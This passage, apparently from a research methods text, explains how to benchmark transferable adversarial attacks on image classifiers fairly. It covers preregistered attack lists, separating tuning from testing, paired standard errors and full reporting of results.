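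Someone testing a defence can fairly run many attacks and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The aim is to get as close as possible to the worst-case accuracy that Uesato and colleagues describe, and every success proves that the model has a weakness on that image. For a set of attacks $A$ and a deterministic victim $h$, the accuracy that remains is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\min_{a\in A}\mathbf{1}\big(h(x'_{n,a})=y_n\big).$$

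If two attacks each fool the model on 50 of 100 images, with 20 images in common, together they fool it on 80, and its accuracy is 20%. Adding a third attack can lower this figure but can't raise it. The result is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy for those images, so trying more attacks can't make the defence look weaker than it is. Comparing two defences still requires testing both against the same attacks. If a defence makes random changes, the number of attempts also needs to be fixed, since a model that gives random answers will eventually make a mistake.

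The same score is unfair for ranking attacks. Suppose 20 variants each fool the victim on 10% of images, independently of one another. At least one of them will succeed on 88% of images, but an attacker who sends one altered version of each image will succeed only 10% of the time. A rival attack that succeeds on 30% of images with its only version is three times as likely to work. The 88% would be relevant if the attacker could send all 20 versions and needed only one to work, but then the rival attack should also get 20 tries.

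Choosing the best variant for each victim has a milder version of the same problem, because the attacker would need to know which model the victim is, or at least what kind of model.

### Testing an imagined gradient rule

Suppose a researcher invents a gradient rule called G. At each step, G computes gradients at the image and at four random points nearby, then gives more weight to the gradients that agree. A fair test could go as follows.

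1. **Declare the attacks to be tested.** Before running the main test, the researcher posts a dated list. It names G, a plain average over the same five points, VT with four noisy copies, and MEF, the strongest gradient rule in the 2026 retest, cut down to the same cost. Each rule runs with every on-or-off combination of DI, TI and SI, which gives 4 × 8 = 32 attacks. Each runs for ten steps with five gradient computations per step. The list also gives a reason for every exclusion, such as never combining two gradient rules.

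2. **Tune both sides equally.** Every attack gets six random settings from ranges on the list, for 192 trials in all. An equal number of trials isn't perfectly fair, since people have had years to learn good ranges for the older rules, but the list lets readers see the ranges.

3. **Choose on validation data.** The researcher runs the trials on 500 separate images (as in TA-Bench) from three surrogates, scores them on four validation victims and keeps the best setting for each attack. After this step, nothing changes.

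4. **Test on held-out images and models.** The 32 tuned attacks run once on 5,000 new images against 15 new victims, the number that TA-Bench held out. The victims should include different kinds of model, not only larger versions of the validation models.

5. **Report paired differences.** The researcher compares G with each rival on the same images, as described below.

6. **Publish every result.** This includes the 192 tuning trials and the attacks on which G did worse. A claim about the search itself would also need the random-selection control described earlier.

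The test requires about 38 million gradient computations, 14.4 million for tuning and 24 million for the final run. At the speed implied by Liu and Wang's timings, they would take about three days on one machine.

Paired differences are more precise because difficult images are difficult for both attacks. Suppose that on 1,000 images and one victim, G and plain averaging both succeed on 560, only G succeeds on 70, only averaging succeeds on 40 and neither succeeds on 330. G's success rate is 63% and averaging's is 60%. Treating these as results from separate sets of images would give the 3-point difference a standard error of 2.2 points. The paired calculation uses the images on which the attacks disagree:

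$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}=\frac{1}{1000}\sqrt{70+40-\frac{30^2}{1000}}\approx1.0\text{ point.}$$

Here $b$ is the number of images on which only G succeeds, and $c$ is the number on which only averaging succeeds. The difference is now almost three standard errors instead of less than one and a half.

With 15 victims, the researcher can average each image's difference over the victims before calculating the standard error. This standard error still treats the victims as fixed. To estimate how G would do on other models, the researcher can resample both the victims and the images in a bootstrap. The researcher should also list the difference for each victim.

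The distribution of results matters as much as the average. Suppose that G's advantage over plain averaging on eight combinations of transformations is 3.1, 2.4, 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.6 and −1.5 points. A paper with room for only the first three would report an average gain of 2.4 points, although the average over all eight is 0.8. The full list might also show a pattern, such as losses whenever the base attack includes DI.

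### A cheaper test for small laboratories

A small laboratory can test far fewer attacks and still keep tuning separate from testing. It could compare G with plain averaging and one strong recent rival, each on two base attacks, one without transformations and one with several, for a total of six attacks. With two surrogates, it could try four settings per attack on 200 validation images and two validation victims, then test on 1,000 new images and six new victims. This would take about 1.1 million gradient computations, or roughly two hours at the same speed as before.

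With only 200 images, a success rate near 60% has a standard error of 3.5 points, so the laboratory will sometimes choose a poor setting. This may weaken any of the attacks, but it won't inflate their scores on the new images. Because the paired standard error is about 1 point, the test can't reliably detect a gain much smaller than 2 points. Six victim models are also too few to say much about models in general. If the laboratory saves its altered images, others can test them on more victims without computing new gradients.
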